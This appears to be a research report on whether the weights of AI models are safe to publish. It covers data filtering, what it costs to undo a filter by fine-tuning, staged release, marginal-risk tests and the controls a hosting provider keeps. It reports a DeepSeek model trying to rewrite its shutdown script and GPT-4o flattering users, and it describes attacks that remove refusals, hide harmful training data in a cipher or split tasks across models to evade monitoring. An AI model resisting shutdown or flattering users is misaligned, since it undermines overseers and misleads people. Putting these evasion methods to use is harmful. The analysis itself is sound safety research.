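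The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After attackers fine-tuned the model on harmful data from the same collection that PATCHER had trained against, it gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. With harmful data from an unfamiliar collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more data. The unfamiliar collection is the better guide to real attacks because attackers choose their own data, and PATCHER gave little protection against it on that benchmark. PATCHER's inventors produced these figures themselves, and outside researchers have tended to find less protection than inventors report.

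### Deep Ignorance

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it and there is no need to hide it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of this in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without certain kinds of biology. For safety, they used "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts closely related to making biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

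The filter had two stages, because examining hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computation. The first stage searched each training document for technical terms, using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents separated the remaining documents that were about the unwanted subject from those that only mentioned it. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model.

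O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main part of pretraining, they removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.42% of the total. For a final stage on better and more specialised text, they compared two filters. The strong filter again removed every flagged document (9.36%), while the weak filter kept those that the classifier labelled harmless and removed 4.96%.

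Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which is small by commercial standards. The unfiltered model correctly answered about half the questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge with four options per question. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

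O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that relied on circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it soon made circuit breaking ineffective. A downstream developer is therefore much less likely to accidentally undo filtering than circuit breaking.

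The longest attack they ran lasted 10,000 steps, so the result doesn't show how much more the models could have withstood. Again, the inventors of the defence tested it themselves. Filtering seems to last longer than unlearning, but how much longer depends on the filter, the subject and the test. Rathi and Radford's experiments support this ranking, but sometimes show a smaller gap. In their largest models, undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

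### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer on their own but did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine would have the same weakness.

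Circuit breaking stopped the models from using biology even when the answer was in the prompt, but fine-tuning removes that protection. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and in some cases the model scored higher on the proxy tests.

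O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model may add little if it relies on a search engine to find the information, since a person could use the search engine directly. This argument has some merit, but a model can read faster than a person and explain what it finds. The test was easy, since each abstract contained the answer to its question. Working out a laboratory procedure from dozens of papers, some of them wrong, requires judgement about the field. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers online more effectively than other people do, and suggest that the same could be true of models. If so, a filtered model would remain worse at dangerous research even with access to the whole internet. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

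### Where filtering has not worked

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier model's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it didn't. This result looks at first like evidence against filtering.

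Halving a dataset, however, still leaves half of it in place, and if the same facts appear in many documents, a model can learn them from what remains. The comparison shows that a mild reduction achieved little, but it doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document their word search flagged. It also shows that a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data means little without the amount removed and a test of the result. According to Casper and colleagues, developers' published descriptions of their models often leave out how much data they filtered.

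Whether filtering works also depends on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering. It seems not to work for toxic language, willingness to help with harmful requests, or some narrow scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

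O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in some way. A fact about virology is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that has never seen those documents can't easily produce it. But a model can put an insult together from ordinary words, without any special facts. It may even need to see examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. They present this explanation as speculation, but it fits the results for both knowledge and propensity.

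Data filtering is difficult to apply to cybersecurity because removing everything that helps someone break into a computer would also remove much of what helps a programmer secure one. Code is also a large part of what people want from these models, so removing too much would make them much less useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences available but adds that researchers have not established which training content leads to which abilities. Developers therefore can't be sure what to remove to prevent hacking.

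### Newer ways to keep knowledge out

Several groups have tried to improve on removing whole documents from training data. Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens, so a news article with one medical paragraph loses only that paragraph. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Models trained with whole documents removed did as well as an ordinary model trained with about one 30th. The effect grew with model size.

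They also tested a common worry about filtering, that a model can't learn to refuse questions on a subject missing from its training data. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. A model trained on data with entire medical documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

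In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. They first remove the documents with the most medical content from the pretraining data. Then, once every 50 steps of pretraining, they update the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the filter alone. In a model a ninth of that size, it took only three times as much.

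The absolute numbers are less impressive. The filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, and the suppressed model did so after 2.09 million. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The tests aren't equivalent, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can improve at that partly by learning how such papers are written. Still, their results suggest that the 300 million figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for filtered models in general. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 describes how much a model lacks when training ends, not how much further training would restore the knowledge.

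*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem with filtering, which denies vaccine researchers the same knowledge it denies terrorists. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to the network, each for one sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, learns from all the virology data, while the rest of the network learns from only some of it. Deleting the module then removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the result was close to that of training on filtered data.

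A developer could therefore train only once, publish the weights without the sensitive modules, and host the complete model for laboratories it has vetted. Roland and colleagues also found that GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but their attacks used only about half a million tokens per subject. They expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of what they had removed.

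### What it costs to undo a filter

The formula for training compute also gives the cost of an attack. For 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single H100 chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about nine hours to run the attack. The attack used about 0.05% as much computation as training the model, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. In O'Brien and colleagues' filter, the classifier alone used about 15 times as much computation as the attack.

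Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reach almost the same figure from O'Brien and colleagues' records, about 10 hours on one newer chip, or $50. They also tested models that work with proteins instead of words. Developers of such models often remove viral proteins from the training data because the models could help someone design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins. This restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 even in the largest model.

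The table compares these experiments. The two costs for Glarou and Jaggi are based on the same formula and a price of $5 per chip-hour, and they don't include the time needed to set up a run.

| Experiment | Model | What the developers kept out | Fine-tuning in the test | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to weapons | 305 million tokens, the longest attack | About $50 |
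| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens to match an unfiltered model | Less than 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens to match an unfiltered model | About 5 cents |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | At most 1.4 billion tokens to match an unfiltered model | $47 to $79 |

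Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but not enough to stop a well-funded attacker. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so by the same formula 300 million tokens would take about 40 chip-hours, or $200. It isn't clear whether larger models also need more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues found that they do, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Even if Kimi needed a hundred times as many tokens, fine-tuning it would cost about $20,000, which is trivial for a government and affordable for a well-funded criminal group.

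### Is the real barrier compute, skill or data?

A lack of skill may stop some attackers even if the need for computing power doesn't. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might want to misuse a model can't yet fine-tune one, and that a model with a trillion parameters is harder to handle because it has to run across many chips at once. But skill limits who can fine-tune a model more than how much fine-tuning they can do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has what they need to run several thousand. And only one person has to succeed, because that person can upload the modified model for everyone else.

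O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that the difficulty of getting data will hold attackers back. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. Wallace and colleagues provide some support for this, as building some of the biology datasets for their own tests took more expertise than a beginner is likely to have.

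The $200,000, though, overstates what an attacker would have to spend on biology data, because it also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and for datasets on other subjects. For their attack, O'Brien and colleagues used scientific writing, much of which anyone can read. Data was no obstacle in the protein experiment, because most of the relevant viral sequences are in public databases. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining data is a meaningful bottleneck.

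Whether a safeguard can be trained to survive modification probably depends on the safeguard. Removing refusals takes very little data, because the knowledge is already in the model. In TamperBench's preliminary tests on larger models, 64 examples were enough. An attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to find it first, which is easy if it is in published papers and hard if it exists only in a few laboratories or is known only to people who have done the work.

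Filtering therefore protects best when someone also controls access to the data. Maiwald and colleagues recommend restricting access either to the models or to the data needed to train them for dangerous tasks. One of their results suggests that restricting data could work: their models needed proteins from a virus family to become good at predicting that family, and did not readily learn to do so from other families. If the sequences of the most dangerous viruses were hard to obtain, $80 of computing time would not be enough to restore what the filter had removed.

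## How does a developer decide whether to publish the weights?

Publishing the weights is the last decision about a model that its upstream developer makes alone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI published that August. People downloaded it from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to take it back. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, though waiting has some drawbacks for researchers, users and its own business.

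### Releasing in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It started with a version that had 124 million parameters and published the full version, with 1.5 billion, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Each version had different weights, so OpenAI had to judge larger versions by experience with smaller ones.

Developers can instead widen access to a single model in steps, publishing the weights last. The Chinese developer Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 because it was worried about misuse. It first had vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, with the model still running on its own servers. It published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. This account comes from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

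Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its model Inkling on launch day in July 2026, after outside organisations had tested it. For a lighter model, Inkling-Small, the company offered a preview and held the weights back until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

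While a developer hosts a model only on its own servers, it can watch how people try to misuse the model, then improve the safeguards or cancel the release of the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who offers fine-tuning at this stage would usually not want to restrict the training data, because that would hide the kinds of misuse that will follow publication. A hosted trial still won't reveal all misuse, because anyone with serious criminal plans has a reason to wait for the weights, whose use nobody monitors.

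Staged release also involves a tension, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) acknowledges. Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but widening access each time lets in more people who might misuse it. The company proposes giving vetted defenders early access and keeping the stages short, since lessons about one model go out of date when better ones appear.

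### Can a developer share only part of a model?

Casper and colleagues examine three techniques that would let people run a model partly or wholly on their own machines without giving them weights they can freely use. In principle, each could serve as a step between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

In split deployment, users get some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on a server. The two parts have to exchange data for every token the model generates, which makes it slow. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the private part if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as it grows. A developer could keep most of the layers private to be safe, but the model would then differ little from a hosted one.

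Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so a copy will not run anywhere else. Users would need those chips, which would exclude many of the people open weights are supposed to help.

The last technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish encrypted weights but keep the ability to encrypt users' requests, so those requests would have to pass through its API. This takes so much computation that existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has more than ten thousand times as many.

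### Why test a modified model?

Before a developer publishes weights, it needs to know what people could do with the model after changing it. Tests of the unmodified model can greatly understate this. On an OpenAI test made up of detailed questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the same model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

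The filters around a hosted model can distort results too. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls fine-tuning a model for harm and measuring the result a crucial step before an open-weight release. Testers need the weights to do this, since querying the model through an API gives only a lower bound on what it can do. According to the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them is wider in larger models.

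### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues played an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with 117 billion parameters. They trained away its refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

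For biology, they gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on specialist questions. In early experiments it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

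They then compared the modified model with o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a hosted model by tricking it.

| Area | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
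| Biology, four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Hacking | Equal or worse on every test | Not compared |

The hacking results were reassuring because the models had general weaknesses, and that reason no longer holds. Training improved the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed an attack in simulated computer networks without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Later models are much better at long tasks. In April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating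 systems and browsers and had written working attacks without human guidance.

OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of gpt-oss rested on two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology or hacking. In biology, that level means giving a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

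Outside experts reviewed the method before release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. One result was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting based on procedures not available online.

The study could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so the comparison probably understates those models' worst-case abilities and makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not train gpt-oss on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier, so a determined attacker might have got further.

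### Who has published such a test since?

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Inkling became a second case that July, when Thinking Machines reported a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. The company also ran its own safety tests, and four outside organisations ran theirs. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input, or the ease of customising the model, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is useful because two models with the same test scores can differ in how much work a criminal must do to misuse them.

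No Chinese developer seems to have published an equivalent, although Chinese companies make many of the most capable open-weight models. Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI says that testing a model under malicious fine-tuning should be a necessary step before release, but it describes the evaluations of GLM-5.3 only in general terms.

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires every model intended for open release to undergo tests without the filters that protect its hosted service. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the risks these tests cover: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Testing without filters improves on testing the hosted product, but it is a weaker test than OpenAI's because the model keeps its trained refusals.

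### The marginal risk test

The second question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss is an example of a marginal risk test, the most common argument for publishing a model that has some dangerous abilities. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. For a single release:

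marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

A model that explains how to grow a common bacterium adds very little if any textbook does the same.

A proper comparison needs a fuller analysis than a test score provides, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* summarises six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. The analyst specifies who might do what harm, estimates the existing risk, and assesses how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk the new weights would add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had often disagreed because each covered only some of these steps, and that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse.

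The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, used the same test in its 2024 report on open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

The main weakness of the test is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers may publish any model that adds up to 5 points of dangerous capability to the best existing open model. Ten releases that add 3 points each would all pass:

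10 × 3 = 30 points

Nobody would have approved a single release that added 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

Something similar happened on a small scale during OpenAI's review of gpt-oss. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but it added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. These models were good enough at biology for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, which made its release easier to justify even though gpt-oss itself was no safer.

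The test also depends on which models count as already available. If a hosted model has a dangerous ability that its provider mostly keeps people from using, publishing the weights of an equally capable model could add a great deal of risk. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it is often difficult to establish a baseline that developers can share.

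### Would a fixed limit work better?

One remedy is to set a limit that doesn't move when someone publishes a new model. If the limit in the example were 20 points above the starting level, the sixth release would pass at 18 points and the seventh would fail at 21. OpenAI used both kinds of test for gpt-oss, since its "High" level doesn't depend on what other companies have released.

A fixed limit works only if tests can show that a model is below it. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer of an open-weight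 model has to resolve such doubts before release or accept the risk permanently.

A fixed limit also restrains only the developers who adopt it. If another company publishes a model at 21 points, refusing to release a similar one prevents much less harm, and the marginal-risk argument for releasing it becomes persuasive again.

Defenders of the marginal test can also reply that 30 points of extra capability need not mean 30 points of extra harm. If the ten releases take several years, software companies may fix many vulnerabilities in that time, and laboratories that make DNA to order may improve their checks on customers. Kapoor and colleagues include defences in their analysis for this reason. The reply is sound when someone has measured the improvement, but a developer shouldn't assume that defences have kept pace just because time has passed.

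DeepSeek's policy combines the two approaches. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight model in a given risk area, it only has to pass the ordinary safety tests. If a model matches or beats the best open-weight model, DeepSeek must also analyse it against "red lines", outcomes the company considers unacceptable, and a committee must approve the release. If a model matches the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services, the weights stay private unless DeepSeek documents a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. Approval for the hosted service doesn't count as approval for publishing the weights.

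This design is better than a marginal test alone. All ten releases in the example would trigger the red-line analysis, because each one beats the best open model before it. But if another developer publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as dangerous and need only the ordinary tests.

### Proposals for tiered release

Several groups have proposed that developers match a model's openness to its risk. Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance for deploying foundation models gives different advice depending on a model's abilities and how the developer plans to release it. For the most advanced models, it recommends starting with staged or restricted access and considering open weights only once there is confidence that the risks are under control.

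The UK AI Security Institute offers a set of techniques instead of formal tiers. Its researchers count filtering the training data and auditing the model with full access among the most important. They also list withholding a high-risk model's weights as an option.

Özcan and colleagues develop the idea of tiered access furthest. Under their proposal, most models would remain open, but a model that exceeded a safety threshold and still had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials. They take this idea from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who is asking for data and how they will protect it. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

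| Proposal | What determines how open a release can be | What happens to the riskiest models |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | The model's abilities and the planned form of release | Staged or restricted access first |
| UK AI Security Institute | Audits that include malicious fine-tuning, along with other measures | The developer can keep the weights private |
| Özcan and colleagues | Evidence of safety, judged against shared standards | Vetted researchers get access, or nobody outside the company does |
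| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Green, yellow or red zone, depending on ability, likely users, setting and society's defences | The developer suspends the release |

The proposals differ most over who should set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to take the lead, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity, because otherwise one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI leaves more to developers and accepts that they will reach different conclusions about the same model. Its advantage is that companies can use it now, whereas shared standards don't yet exist.

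Restricted access is also hard to sustain. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. A sandbox avoids that danger, but it costs money to run and doesn't let people use the model freely in their own work. Özcan and colleagues concede that some future models may not fit any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

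### What commercial pressure does

Developers make these decisions while competing for customers. Publishing a model's weights for free can attract people who may then pay for related services. Thinking Machines, for example, sells customisation through a product called Tinker, and Inkling gives customers a model to customise. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as facing cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot, whose models customers can run and adapt themselves. A company that publishes its weights partly to win such customers loses some of that advantage with each month it spends on testing.

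Delaying release for safety may also achieve little if competitors don't wait. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic judged its hosted model Claude Opus 4 to carry a potentially high risk of helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but it shows why a cautious developer might doubt that its caution makes much difference. The marginal risk test adds to the temptation to publish, because a developer whose model narrowly fails can wait for a rival to publish something similar and then pass.

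A company that earns most of its revenue from hosted access has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, and it can present that choice as a safety measure. Whether a company publishes or withholds its weights, outsiders need to see the evidence behind the decision, and they often can't. For example, Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

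At DeepSeek, the committee that approves riskier releases has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams. It invites outside experts when it considers them necessary. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with profit. A committee of the company's own staff will find that conflict hardest to resolve over the company's best model, because customers want that model most and it is the most likely to need the committee's approval.

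## What can a developer still control when it hosts the model itself?

A developer that does not publish its model's weights keeps the nine controls in the table below. They all depend on the developer having the only copy of the weights.

| Control | What the provider needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Proof of who the customer is, and sometimes who the customer's own users are | False or borrowed identities; resellers; apps that pass on strangers' requests |
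| Input and output filters | The text of each request and answer | Harmful requests that look harmless, or that an attacker has reworded |
| Usage monitoring | Stored conversations, linked over time and between accounts | Work split between several accounts or providers |
| Rate limits | A count of each account's requests | Many accounts that each stay under the limit; harm that takes only a few requests |
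| Screening of fine-tuning data | The customer's training examples | Examples that look innocent or are in code |
| Account bans | A way to recognise the same person later | A new account in another name |
| Updates | Evidence of a fault, and tests of the replacement | New faults; fixes that block legitimate work |
| Rollback | A working earlier version | Faults that the earlier version shares; harm done before anyone notices |
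| Withdrawal | Control over every service that runs the model | Stolen copies; the loss to legitimate users |

### Knowing who is asking, and for what

Most providers know little about their users. An ordinary account requires little more than an email address and a payment card. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. The document identifies the person who verified the account, who may not be the person using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, notes that requests also reach models through internal tools and autonomous agents. Staff or contractors may therefore be using a model without logging in to it.

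Filters check the request instead of the person making it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they work on Claude Fable 5, a hosted model the company released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers read each exchange and block it if they detect a dangerous request or answer. Cybersecurity is difficult for them because attackers and defenders can both ask a model to find flaws in software. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and accepted that this would annoy users.

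Such a margin is expensive because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of those but also wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests:

harmful requests blocked = 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The filter stops about a hundred legitimate requests for every harmful one, and making it stricter usually worsens the ratio.

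A margin makes some attacks less serious. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter blocked only as a precaution, a narrow one gets a particular harmful answer, and a universal one opens up a whole class of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours on the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, though the company expects someone eventually will. Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks that the filters miss. Some customers dislike this requirement, which is reasonable for a company with confidential documents.

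Monitoring fails when no single provider sees the whole task. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can send the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong hosted model and the harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. The strong model's provider sees only harmless requests. Open-weight models make this easy, so they weaken the controls on hosted models too.

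### Screening customers' fine-tuning

A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can read their training examples first. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed why it should when they removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). A filter could catch examples like those, but they also weakened the model's refusals with examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful.

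In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) got harmful training data past inspection. They used harmless text to teach GPT-4 a cipher, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. No individual example looked dangerous. The fine-tuned model complied with 99% of harmful requests in the cipher but still refused those in plain English, so ordinary safety tests would not have revealed the change.

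If a provider rejected training data that looks encoded, it would turn away some customers with legitimate reasons to use unusual formats, and it could still miss messages that an attacker hides in ordinary sentences. The provider's main advantage comes after training, because the customised model stays on its servers, where the provider can monitor its use and delete it.

### Going back to an earlier version

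A provider that hosts its own model can undo a mistake quickly, though a lot can go wrong first. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its formal tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI had also started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped cause the sycophancy because people tend to reward flattery. Having the only copy of the model didn't help the company notice the fault before release.

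### The order of 12 June 2026

Providers can also switch a model off completely, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic do so. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable went to the public with the filters described above, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

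Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. How serious this was remains disputed, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read and repair some code, and that this had turned up a few minor, known flaws.

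At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not permanent residents. The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but did not explain what they might do with them.

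The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

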